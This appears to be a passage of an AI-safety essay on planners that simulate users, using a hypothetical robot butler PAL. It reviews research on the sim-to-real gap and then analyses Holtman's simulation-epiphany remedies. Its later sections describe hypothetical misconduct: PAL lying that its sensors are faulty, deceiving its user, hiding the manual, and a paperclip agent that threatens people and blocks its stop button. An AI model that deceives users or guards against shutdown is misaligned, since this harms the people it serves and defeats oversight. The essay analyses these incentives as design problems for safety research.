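The simulated users in Wang and colleagues' study receive a description of their own situation and the dialogue so far, but not the assistant's strategy. SCOPE predicts the user's next answer from the conversation alone. He, Liao and colleagues' system predicts it from the user's persona, the user's last message and the strategy the assistant is considering. None of these designs explicitly represents what the user believes about how the assistant chooses its words. In such a design, PAL's simulated Dave does not model PAL, so the regress never begins.

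The real Dave may know that PAL rehearses. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that the coffee machine will break within a month unless he descales it, and PAL tells him that it will. If PAL would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise Dave's estimate to 69%. But if PAL says whatever worked best in its simulations, it might say this whether or not it was true, and his estimate should stay at 20%.

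A simulated Dave who believes what PAL says will therefore be too easy to persuade. If PAL learned that the real Dave ignored the warning, and so used the warning only when it was true, Dave would find it convincing again, and PAL would again have a reason to misuse it. This is the same kind of loop as in the coffee example, but these planners cannot represent it.

A language model may well notice an obvious sales pitch, since it can read the dialogue. But the dialogue does not show that the assistant tried out many other sentences first.

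### Comparisons with real users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real behaviour. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders while a language model plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

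Each simulator received a score from 0 to 100, the average of six measures. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information customers give and when, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to problems. The other two compare how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7.

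The simulated customers were too polite and too helpful. GPT-4o, for example, used a polite expression in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human customer gave details only when asked and took eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full, cooperative sentences and finished in three.

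When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves, while many simulators politely suggested another approach. The evidence for this difference is weaker because the researchers counted certain words and phrases across whole conversations without checking whether each one followed a mistake by the agent.

These differences affected the agent's success rate. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

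A planner also has to score each rollout, and the scores can mislead it even if the simulated user is perfect. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's length. The benchmark's automatic check looks only at whether the database ends up in the right state, but customers considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed this check.

Neither prompting nor specialized training closed the gap. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as they intended, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within the GPT family. The people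 in the study were also playing a part, so they may differ from real customers seeking refunds.

### Errors that depend on the task and the person

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulators can be too easy or too hard, by varying amounts, so a planner can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount. They selected 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, ranging from the easiest to the hardest for an agent with a simulated customer, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

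On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39% with Americans. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be luck, because the researchers judged each task's difficulty from five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a one-in-three chance of failing all five.

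The error also depended on who the customer was. Among Americans, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants under 35, simulations were least accurate for Indians and AAVE speakers. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, in 39.4% of tasks compared with 50.6% for Standard American English speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% for AAVE speakers and 52.1% for Standard American English speakers.

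The choice of simulator also affected the results. The same agent's success rate was 67% with one version of Claude Sonnet playing the customer and 76% with another.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the agent alone for 49% of failed conversations with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. With people, the most common source of failure was the customer, for example through misunderstanding or incomplete instructions. A planner that learned only from simulated failures would therefore put too little effort into preventing misunderstandings.

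### Can we tell a good simulator from a bad one?

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator to test whether four existing sets of metrics would give it lower scores. For example, they made it approve broken work, pursue a different goal, switch languages, end conversations early or favour one agent over others. Of ten kinds of damage, two sets of metrics detected six, one detected five and one detected none.

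The set that detected none was the behavioural part of Xuhui Zhou and colleagues' index. It compares averages over many conversations, which can look normal even when individual users abandon their goals. The score of 76.0 may therefore be weak evidence about whether a simulator is fit for planning. The higher success rates with simulated customers don't rely on the index, so they are separate evidence of a gap.

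Some metrics gave damaged simulated users higher scores than undamaged ones. When Hengguang Zhou and colleagues compared groups of undamaged users with groups that approved broken work, the best metric in one set scored the undamaged group higher only about 1% of the time.

None of the four sets detected favouritism toward one agent. Such favouritism is especially important for planning because a planner compares possible replies much as a benchmark compares agents. If the simulated Dave is 20 percentage points too likely to agree whatever PAL says, PAL's forecasts are wrong but it still chooses the best reply. If he is too likely to agree after only one of the replies, PAL may choose that reply because of the error.

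Simulated users can fail to tell good work from bad even when nobody has damaged them. In one example from Hengguang Zhou and colleagues, a simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent made the images, while another only wrote descriptions to paste into an image generator. The user called both results "perfect".

A new set of metrics detected all ten kinds of damage, partly by checking whether simulated users ranked agents in the same order as real users, but its designers knew what damage to look for. The metrics were also poor at judging individual conversations. When the threshold was set so that only 5% of the damaged conversations passed, the best metric rejected 90% of the undamaged ones.

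They then used the new metrics to compare six simulators, and found that the most lifelike ones were not necessarily the best at ranking agents. The simulator whose overall behaviour was closest to real users' scored 87 out of 100 on that measure, and its rankings of nine agents agreed with real users' rankings on about 26 of the 36 pairs. Another scored only 79 for behaviour but agreed on about 30 pairs.

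### How search selects the simulator's mistakes

A planner looks for the action with the best predicted result. A prediction can be high because the action is good or because the simulator overrates it, and the search cannot tell which. Suppose PAL considers three ways to get Dave to descale the coffee machine:

| PAL's approach | Simulated Dave agrees | Real Dave agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what is putting him off | 65% | 60% |
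| Explain the benefits | 60% | 50% |
| Keep repeating the request | 85% | 30% |

The simulated Dave is fairly accurate about the first two approaches, but he is too polite to get annoyed. PAL therefore keeps repeating the request, expecting an 85% chance of success, but succeeds only 30% of the time. Choosing at random would have worked 47% of the time. More rollouts would only estimate the wrong figure of 85% more precisely. If PAL's designers test it with the same simulator, they will also measure an 85% success rate.

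The problem arises even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose PAL has ten possible replies, of which one would work 60% of the time and the others 50%. For each reply, the simulator's estimate is equally likely to be correct, 20 points too high or 20 points too low. If PAL chooses the reply with the highest estimate, it picks the best one only about 34% of the time. The estimated success rate of its chosen reply averages 73%, but the actual rate averages 53%, barely more than the 51% it would get by choosing at random.

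If PAL compared the best reply with only one of the others, it would predict 66% and get 57%. In this example, considering more replies makes both the prediction and the result worse, because PAL has more chances to pick one that the simulator overrates. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

Looking further ahead can make planning worse too. Suppose the simulated Dave has a 95% chance of staying patient through each turn of a conversation, while the real Dave has an 80% chance. The simulator overestimates Dave's chance of staying patient throughout by 15 percentage points for a one-turn plan, but by 45 points for a five-turn plan (77% instead of 33%). A planner that relies on this simulator will be too willing to choose long conversations.

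### Evidence that this happens

He, Liao and colleagues found that GDP-Zero, the earlier tree-search planner, did worse than an assistant with no planning when the simulated users had varied personas. It succeeded in 33% of charity conversations, compared with 45% without planning, and in 60% of emotional support conversations, compared with 64%. One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that GDP-Zero searched for replies that would work on a typical simulated user, and these worked less well on users with stronger personalities.

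*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, although its assistants learned from simulated conversations in advance and did not search during a conversation. Training can exploit a simulator's mistakes just as search can, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score.

Researchers trained copies of one assistant with different simulators. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with two assistants side by side, and chose the better reply at each turn.

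Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people preferred its replies to the untrained assistant's only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of its comparisons with the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator.

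With the role-playing simulator as the user, the two trained assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7, even though people noticed a difference between them. Language models awarded the scores, so some of the gain may have come from exploiting the judges' mistakes rather than the simulated user's.

Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing simulator by giving it real opening messages and varied personas. The assistants trained with it then did better on a benchmark of real requests, but not as well as those trained with the simulator based on real messages. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator made no significant difference, but using one for the simulator based on real messages produced better assistants.

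A simulator trained on real messages can still become inaccurate if the assistant changes, because it learned from people's responses to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to remain realistic as the assistant learns to behave differently. The same problem affects a planner that searches for unusual replies, because the training data contain few examples of how people react to them.

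## Do people, simulated or real, act differently when they know they are being modelled?

Even a simulator trained on real messages can be inaccurate if knowing about the simulation changes behaviour. A language model playing Dave may recognise a test and give the answer the test seems to call for. The real Dave may answer PAL differently because he knows PAL is learning from him. Researchers have studied both reactions, but mostly in separate experiments with different tasks.

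### Models that recognise the experiment

People who guess what an experiment is about may behave differently, sometimes to please the experimenter. Psychologists call the cues that give the purpose away demand characteristics, and usually try to hide them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, warn that a language model standing in for a person may also detect that it is being tested and adapt its answers.

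*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measures how often models could notice. The researchers collected 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers, all with language models as the participants, and tested six recent models on them:

1. Give the model the instructions that the simulated participants received.
2. Tell it to forget those instructions and infer what the user wants. It must decide whether the design repeats a known social experiment, and name the phenomenon that the user is studying.
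3. Ask three language models to judge the answer, which has to name the phenomenon and explain how it works.

The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in a pilot that used 39 papers and older models, such as GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that more capable models are less suitable for these simulations. But the two figures come from different sets of papers, so the newer models may not explain the whole increase.

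Recognition also depended on the subject. The models identified 95% of simulations about dividing a sum of money, 71% of those about persuasion and debate, 54% of those about negotiation, and 8% of those about how crowds move, although the last figure is based on only a few studies. The persuasion and debate category includes persuading people to donate to charity, which some conversation planners try to do. A simulated person walking down a hallway probably has less to recognise than one haggling over a price.

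The test shows what a model can infer when asked. In an ordinary simulation nobody asks, and the question itself reveals that somebody is studying a phenomenon. Many people could guess the purpose of a customer survey if asked, but they fill it in without thinking about its purpose.

Some evidence suggests that models can detect a simulation or test without being told about it. In a simulation about friends and enemies, the agents' reasoning frequently mentioned the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of such relationships before they decided whom to like. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from AI evaluations and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. However, those models were judging tests of AI systems, not playing human participants.

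A model that recognises an experiment may still not reproduce the textbook result. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, replayed 12 published experiments with ten language models as the participants. The experiments included Nagel's guessing game and a famous study in which people chose differently when the same outcomes were described as gains or as losses. On agreement with the human results about whether each effect exists and in which direction, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the size of the effects, the best model scored 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the average score for unrelated results. If the models recognised these experiments, they did not reliably reproduce the human results.

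Liu and colleagues also told the models to act as human participants in a psychological study, which made the experiment explicit. This lowered the first score for eight of the ten models compared with no such instruction, but the average fell only from 0.46 to 0.44. Even this small change may have nothing to do with awareness, because the models were also being told to play a human.

### Five simulations under stricter conditions

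The PIMMUR researchers reran five published simulations after changing features that they thought had distorted the results.

| Simulation | Main change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Final share of believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Telephone game | No instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible" | Messages lost their meaning faster |
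| Friends and enemies | Agents had personalities and inferred relationships from conversation | Share of "balanced" groups fell from 61% to 34% |
| Following the herd | Agents heard other opinions in conversation, not as a list of answers | Agents switched to the others' answer less often |
| Making friends | Agents talked to one another and no longer saw how many friends each had | Friendships had a similar distribution in both versions |

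The fake news and telephone reruns provide little evidence about awareness, because they removed instructions that told the agents how to behave, and an agent can obey an instruction without knowing it is in an experiment. Such instructions are common. Language models judged that about half of the prompts in the 576 simulations steered the agents towards the expected result, although their verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones. In the friend-making simulation, hiding the number of friends made the purpose less obvious, but a few agents still collected most of the friendships.

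The simulation of friends and enemies provides the best evidence that awareness matters. According to Heider's theory, people avoid certain combinations of relationships, such as being friends with two people who are enemies. In the original version, each agent learned how all three members of its group felt about one another, then said whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. In the rerun, the agents worked out the relationships by talking and described their opinions in their own words, which software then classified as positive or negative.

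The researchers tried to separate the effects of these changes. Conversation alone made almost no difference. They report that, in balanced groups, giving the agents personalities lowered the share by 14 percentage points and keeping them unaware lowered it by 26. But the whole redesign lowered the share by only 26 points, so the two effects cannot be added together. If the researchers introduced the changes one after another, as their description suggests, unawareness contributed only the last 12 points.

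Even those 12 points may have another cause. To keep the agents unaware, the researchers stopped telling them how the others felt about one another. An agent that doesn't know two of its friends hate each other has no reason to take sides, even if it knows Heider's theory. But *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that agents who befriended two enemies typically remarked on the conflict and kept both friendships, so at least some of them knew of it and still departed from the theory.

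The herd simulation has the same problem. The odds that an agent switched its answer were about one and a half times as high in the original version, which showed the agent a list of eight others' choices. The list resembles a classic conformity experiment, but it also makes the majority easier to see than a conversation does.

The reruns also used older models than the recognition test, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so they do not show how the models that recognised 65% of the experiments would have behaved in them. The reruns compared two simulations with each other, not with people, so a drop in balanced groups does not show that the simulation became more lifelike.

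### Hiding the purpose

The simplest remedy is to disguise the experiment. PIMMUR replaced direct questions about a theory with open ones, such as asking an agent to write down its opinion of the other agents. It also used GPT-4o to check the prompts, and discarded any instruction that let GPT-4o name the theory. This check is useful, but a newer model may recognize the theory in a prompt where GPT-4o did not.

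A fair test of disguise would give the agents the same information in each version. One version could list three people's positive and negative opinions of one another, as in the original simulation. Another could convey the same opinions in a story about three neighbours and a broken fence. If the models recognised only the list and behaved differently in the two versions, it would be reasonable to attribute the difference to recognition, provided that several different stories gave the same result.

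The researchers also suggest, but have not tried, using models trained only on old texts, which contain nothing about later experiments. One such model, Talkie-13B, was built to reflect the world only as it stood in 1930. It might be a good participant in a simulation of Heider's 1946 theory, but it would be a poor simulation of Dave. PAL needs to predict how Dave reacts to a robot butler, and the model's training texts would contain nothing about robot butlers.

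### People who know that an AI is learning from them

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, but people often reject low offers. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used this game to test whether people behave differently when an AI is learning from them.

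Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told one group that its choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and showed a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. The control group heard nothing about training.

The 110 people in the training group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the 103 people in the control group did. The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was about 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The two groups responded similarly to higher offers.

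People in the training group might have been acting out of self-interest, since they expected to play against the AI later. A second experiment, with 335 people, added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected more low offers than the control group, by about 0.69 standard deviations, compared with about 0.62 for those who expected to meet the AI themselves. The difference between the two training groups was not significant, so self-interest is unlikely to be the main explanation.

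The sacrifice was small: participants received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. They also had to guess how the AI would learn. Their effort would be worthwhile if it learned to make fair offers, but not if it learned to minimise their earnings. Because only the training groups saw the webcam, some of the effect could come from feeling watched.

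The participants' motives are also uncertain. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the researchers did not ask participants about their reasons. He thinks the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the future.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift across five experiments. When participants returned to play again and were told that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept playing in the new way. If PAL spends a week openly learning from Dave and then stops, Dave may not return to his earlier behaviour. PAL's records from that week could then predict him better than older ones, because he has formed a habit.

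People also shape what recommendation systems learn about them. In 2024 Sarah Cen and colleagues built a music player and gave listeners different accounts of how it chose songs. Listeners told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said that they adapted their behaviour to such systems in daily life. Some ignored things they liked, to avoid seeing too much of them. A system that treated this as a lack of interest would learn the wrong preference.

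These people wanted to influence a machine's future behaviour. The Dave in PAL's rollout has a different concern, because PAL is already making its prediction when he acts.

### People who think an AI has predicted them

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, is closer to his position. Naito and Shirado (2026) turned it into a game for real money in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted that he will take both. The participant knows these rules but not the prediction.

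The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always earns $1 more than taking only box B. But an evidential reasoner, who treats his own choice as evidence of the prediction, may take only box B because he expects that people who do so tend to find it full. The AI made no real predictions, and the researchers told participants nothing about its accuracy.

In the first study, with 200 people, 41% left the dollar when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in box B. In the second, with 601 people, 42% to 45% left it with the AI and 15% with a random process. A short chat with a language model before the choice made no difference. Over both studies, the odds of leaving the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random process (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

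This lowered the average earnings of people in the AI groups by between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on what the AI predicted. Giving up the dollar means losing a quarter of the available $4 if box B is full, and all of the available money if it is empty.

Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That seems too high, because some people left the dollar even when the box was filled at random. The AI accounts only for the difference between the AI and random conditions, which was 15 percentage points in the first study and 27 to 30 in the second.

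It is less clear why people left the dollar. Naito and Shirado suggest that the AI shifted them towards evidential reasoning. If p is the probability that the AI predicts a person correctly, an evidential reasoner expects 3p dollars from taking only box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) from taking both. Leaving the dollar is better only if p is above two-thirds. But participants in the AI groups put its accuracy at about 62% on average, which makes taking only box B worth $1.86 and taking both worth $2.14. Those who left the dollar did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took it. Some may have been confident enough in the AI to justify their choice, but the averages suggest that others acted on a vaguer feeling that it knew what they would do.

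People who knew more about AI were more likely to leave the dollar, so ignorance about AI does not explain the result either. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to leave it. Beliefs about free will made no difference.

The effect also appeared in a third study, which used everyday stories about a job interview, a coupon for mobile data and a freelancing website. The 303 participants made the equivalent choice 11% of the time without a prediction, 27% when an AI had predicted their choice and 37% when a human expert had. Dave might therefore react at least as strongly to an old friend who claimed to know what he would do.

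In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so box B was always empty. In the last round, 31% of this group still took only box B and earned nothing. This was about twice the share who had left the dollar to a random process in the second study, although these were separate experiments.

Others in the group learned to take both boxes, which made the AI's prediction correct more often. Across both groups, its accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, although it never changed a prediction. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some of the change in behaviour is ordinary learning, since anyone who keeps finding a box empty has a reason to take the other one too. But someone who saw only the accuracy figures might think the AI was getting better at predicting people.

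The main lesson for PAL is that people who believe they are being predicted can act differently even when they are not. PAL therefore needs to know what Dave thinks it is doing as well as what it actually does. If he wrongly believes that PAL simulates him before every trip, a rollout that leaves out this belief may predict his behaviour badly.

### Would the copy react like the original?

The models in the PIMMUR audit recognised experiments from their wording, whereas the human participants reacted to being told that an AI was learning from them or had predicted what they would do. A copy of Dave could therefore react strongly to the wording of an experiment and ignore being told about the AI, while Dave himself reacted only to being told. Neither set of experiments tests a simulation epiphany, because none of the people had a reason to suspect that they were copies.

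A copy can also make the same choice as the person for a different reason. Suppose PAL offers Dave an unfair division of the chores. Dave refuses because he wants to teach PAL to be fair, and the copy refuses because it recognises the ultimatum game and knows that people reject low offers. PAL's prediction is correct, but if PAL convinces Dave that it has stopped learning from him, he may accept while the copy still refuses. If PAL instead describes the same offer in a less familiar way, the copy may not recognise the game and may accept an offer that Dave would still refuse.

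To find out whether the reactions match, researchers would have to give people and their copies the same task and vary both cues. Naito and Shirado's stories would be a good starting point, because they are probably harder to recognise than two boxes. The researchers would tell half the people that an AI had predicted their choice, and give each copy the same story and notice as its original. They would then repeat the experiment with the familiar boxes, and check separately which versions the models recognised.

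The important comparison is how much the notice changes the behaviour of the people and of the copies. Suppose it raises the share of people who leave the dollar from 15% to 43%, and the share of copies who do so from 30% to 58%. The copies leave the dollar more often than people do, but they correctly predict the notice's effect, a rise of 28 percentage points. If the notice affected only the people, and the familiar boxes affected only the copies, PAL could not use one group's reaction to predict the other's.

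Such a study could use fewer people than Naito and Shirado's second study. If the notice had half as much effect on the copies as on the people, raising the copies' share from 15% to 29%, about 280 people and 280 copies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects.

Methods for matching people with simulated copies already exist. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people for their opinions on three topics before and after they read comments from Reddit. For each person, a language model received a description of their background and personality, read the same comments and predicted their new opinion.

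The models could not predict people's first opinions from the descriptions. When given the first opinion, five of the six main models showed no significant overall bias in predicting the second, although they still made sizeable errors about individuals. The models also predicted more frequent changes of opinion than people made, but smaller ones. A study of awareness would therefore need to record how each person behaves before the notice and give that record to that person's simulated copy.

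Nobody appears to have compared people with their simulated copies while varying what each knows about being modelled. Pohl and colleagues matched copies with people but did not vary this knowledge. Naito and Shirado did vary what people believed, but their study included no simulated copies of them.

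## What should the planner do with a simulated reaction?

Holtman's remedies for the simulation epiphany can't all be right. PAL could accept the copy's reaction, avoid plans that cause it, or edit the copy to prevent it. Two later ideas are to plan in a deliberately altered model and to change what the real Dave sees. The copy's reaction is useful to PAL only as evidence about Dave, so each remedy has to be judged by whether the real Dave would react the same way if he saw the same thing.

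### Keeping the reaction

If Dave and his copy have the same evidence and reason alike, the copy's reaction is the right prediction, however strange it looks. In the earlier example with 100 rollouts, both carried PAL to the coffee machine. If PAL had discarded this reaction as a glitch, it would have predicted that the trip would take 90 seconds, when it took 30. Many who replied to Holtman leaned towards this view.

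A reaction to the polygons fails the test, so PAL should ignore it, or better, repair the scenery.

But an accurate prediction also shows PAL how to get a lift at Dave's expense. PAL can deceive him without being programmed to, just by comparing scores and finding that route B does well. A paper by Holtman describes a worse case, in which an agent that makes paperclips has an accurate model of people. Its simulations show that threatening people gets more paperclips made, and that the threats work better if it first blocks access to its stop button. Those predictions may be correct. PAL's designers can use the test to check whether a prediction is right, but not to decide whether PAL should be free to exploit it.

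Capping the reward is one way to reduce this incentive. For agents that might tamper with their own sensors, Holtman proposes giving no credit for output above a high estimate of what they could produce without tampering. PAL's designers could similarly give no credit for arriving in less than 60 seconds. A lift on route B would then score no better than driving along route A, and any doubt about whether Dave will help would make route A the better choice. But PAL would also ignore a legitimate shortcut until somebody changed the cap. The cap also doesn't help when route A is closed, because a lift still scores better than 90 seconds of driving.

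### Penalising epiphanies

Another option is to make PAL penalize epiphanies. Suppose each one in a rollout counts as 100 extra seconds. Route B with Dave's help then scores 130, and PAL takes route A.

Suppose PAL has to take route B because a wet floor has closed route A, and Dave doesn't know about the closure. If PAL sets off along route B without saying anything, Dave is certain to have an epiphany and carry it. Explaining truthfully takes 5 seconds and leaves a 20% chance of an epiphany, because Dave suspects that a simulation would include an excuse. Falsely claiming that its sensors are faulty also takes 5 seconds but removes that chance, because Dave no longer believes that PAL never makes mistakes. The table gives each plan's average score in seconds, so lower is better.

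| What PAL does | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 30 | 130 |
| Explains truthfully | 83 | 103 |
| Claims that its sensors are faulty | 95 | 95 |

Without the penalty, PAL says nothing and gets its lift, but with the penalty it lies. Adjusting the penalty never makes the truthful explanation the best plan, because PAL stays silent if the penalty is below 65 seconds and lies if it is above. Holtman recognised that a penalty would give PAL a reason to manipulate the real Dave into never having an epiphany. He said he could accept that if nobody found anything better, since most safety mechanisms involve a trade-off.

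A very large penalty could do more damage. Holtman warns that an agent heavily penalized for letting anything disturb its computer might divert resources into building defences around the computer, which could endanger bystanders. PAL might take similarly extreme measures to keep Dave from wondering about simulations, and hiding the user manual could be the first step.

The penalty also depends on detecting the epiphany. In his 2020 paper, Holtman points out that a sensor can tell whether a robot has broken a vase, but that nobody can build one that reliably detects manipulation. An epiphany is similarly hard to detect. If PAL's model of Dave is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the penalty can apply only to outward signs, such as the copy saying that he is simulated. PAL would then favour plans that give the copy the same idea but keep him from saying so.

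### The five-and-ten problem

PAL could change the copy instead of the score. The copy has his epiphany because he knows that PAL would normally take route A. Holtman suggested that this knowledge spoils any simulation of route B, and that PAL should erase it before the rollout starts. He compared the difficulty to the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses to show what can go wrong when an agent reasons about itself as part of the world.

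Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should take the $10. But if it knows its own program well enough to know which bill it will take, it has to work out what would happen if it took the bill it knows it won't take. The conditional probability of any outcome is then undefined, because the action has probability zero and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero.

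Logic can give a wrong answer. Imagine an agent that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent goes wrong as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
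2. S is then true. The agent does get $5, and it does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement about something that doesn't happen counts as true.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own program.
4. According to Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.

The agent therefore proves S and takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because finding the proof is what makes the statement true.

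Agents that rely less on formal logic can have a similar problem. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. It therefore expects going right to be disastrous. If that is why it always goes left, it is making a mistake.

The copy of Dave reasons in much the same way, concluding that something extraordinary must have happened because PAL never takes route B. One reader rejected the comparison. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent misjudges its options because it treats its own choice as evidence about them, whereas PAL is predicting somebody else, who may or may not be right about being simulated. The reader thought PAL's situation was closer to the guessing contest in *The Princess Bride*.

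The knowledge that causes trouble is in Dave's head, not PAL's. PAL need not know which route it will take, and the agents in Holtman's paper on counterfactual planning never use a learned model of their own behaviour when they plan. But an accurate copy of Dave puts that knowledge back into the plan, because Dave knows PAL well.

Holtman's comparison fits best when the copy is hostile. If the copy attacks, PAL stays on route A, so the copy's assumption that PAL never takes route B remains true. Nothing then tests the prediction, just as nothing tests the agent's belief that taking the $10 would earn it nothing. If the copy helps, PAL takes route B in reality, and the assumption becomes false.

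### Erasing what the copy knows

The forum post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, which Holtman cites for a related kind of erasure, applies that erasure to a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. A perfect predictor puts a million dollars in the box only if it predicts that a person who sees the money will take that box alone, leaving a second box with $1,000. Someone who sees the million can already deduce that he will leave the $1,000, so it seems pointless to ask what he should do. If he forgets that the box is full, he could consistently be either the sort of person who takes one box and gets a million or the sort who takes both and gets $1,000. He can then compare the two and prefer the first.

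The five-and-ten agent can do the same. It forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Every value of p is then possible, so the agent can compare them without contradiction and see that p should be zero. The post describes the method as still informal and leaves open when it is possible to find the right information to erase.

In PAL's case, the erased copy would see a robot in the corridor and step aside, so PAL would predict a 90-second trip and take route A. This gives the sensible answer, but the prediction fails the test because the real Dave has forgotten nothing, and his reaction depends on what he remembers. The agent in the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, can safely forget facts about itself because the value of a banknote doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

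The erased knowledge also affects where Dave walks. Suppose Dave steps into corridor B without looking on 20% of trips because he knows PAL never uses it. A copy who doesn't know which way PAL goes might do so on only 2% of trips. PAL would then underestimate the risk of route B by a factor of ten. Holtman raised this objection to his own proposal, noting that a copy who knows less predicts the real Dave's movements less accurately, which makes PAL more likely to run into him.

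PAL could reduce this danger by using two copies. It could count a collision with either copy, but count help only if the erased copy also gives it. This would keep most of the safety benefit of the accurate model while removing the reward for provoking an epiphany. But PAL would still misjudge how long route B takes whenever the real Dave helps.

Changing the copy's beliefs is easier to justify when Dave's own beliefs would change. If PAL made route B its usual route, Dave would soon get used to seeing it there, so the copy should be used to it too when PAL is deciding whether to make that change. PAL would then be conditioning its forecast on a policy, as in the earlier discussion of forecasts with an "if". This doesn't justify changing the copy's beliefs for a single unexpected trip, because Dave would have had no time to adjust.

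### Planning in an altered world

Holtman's counterfactual planning builds the alteration into the design. The agent first learns a model of the world that is as accurate as possible. Its designers then change the model on purpose. The agent finds the best action in the changed model, which Holtman calls the planning world, and performs that action in the real world.

Holtman's main example is a stop button. The button works in the real world, but in the planning world the agent carries on as usual when somebody presses it, so the agent gains nothing directly by guarding it. He generalizes this with a diagram whose arrows show every influence that leads from the agent's actions to its score. The agent is indifferent to anything that isn't on a path from action to score, so designers can remove an incentive by cutting or redirecting the right arrows.

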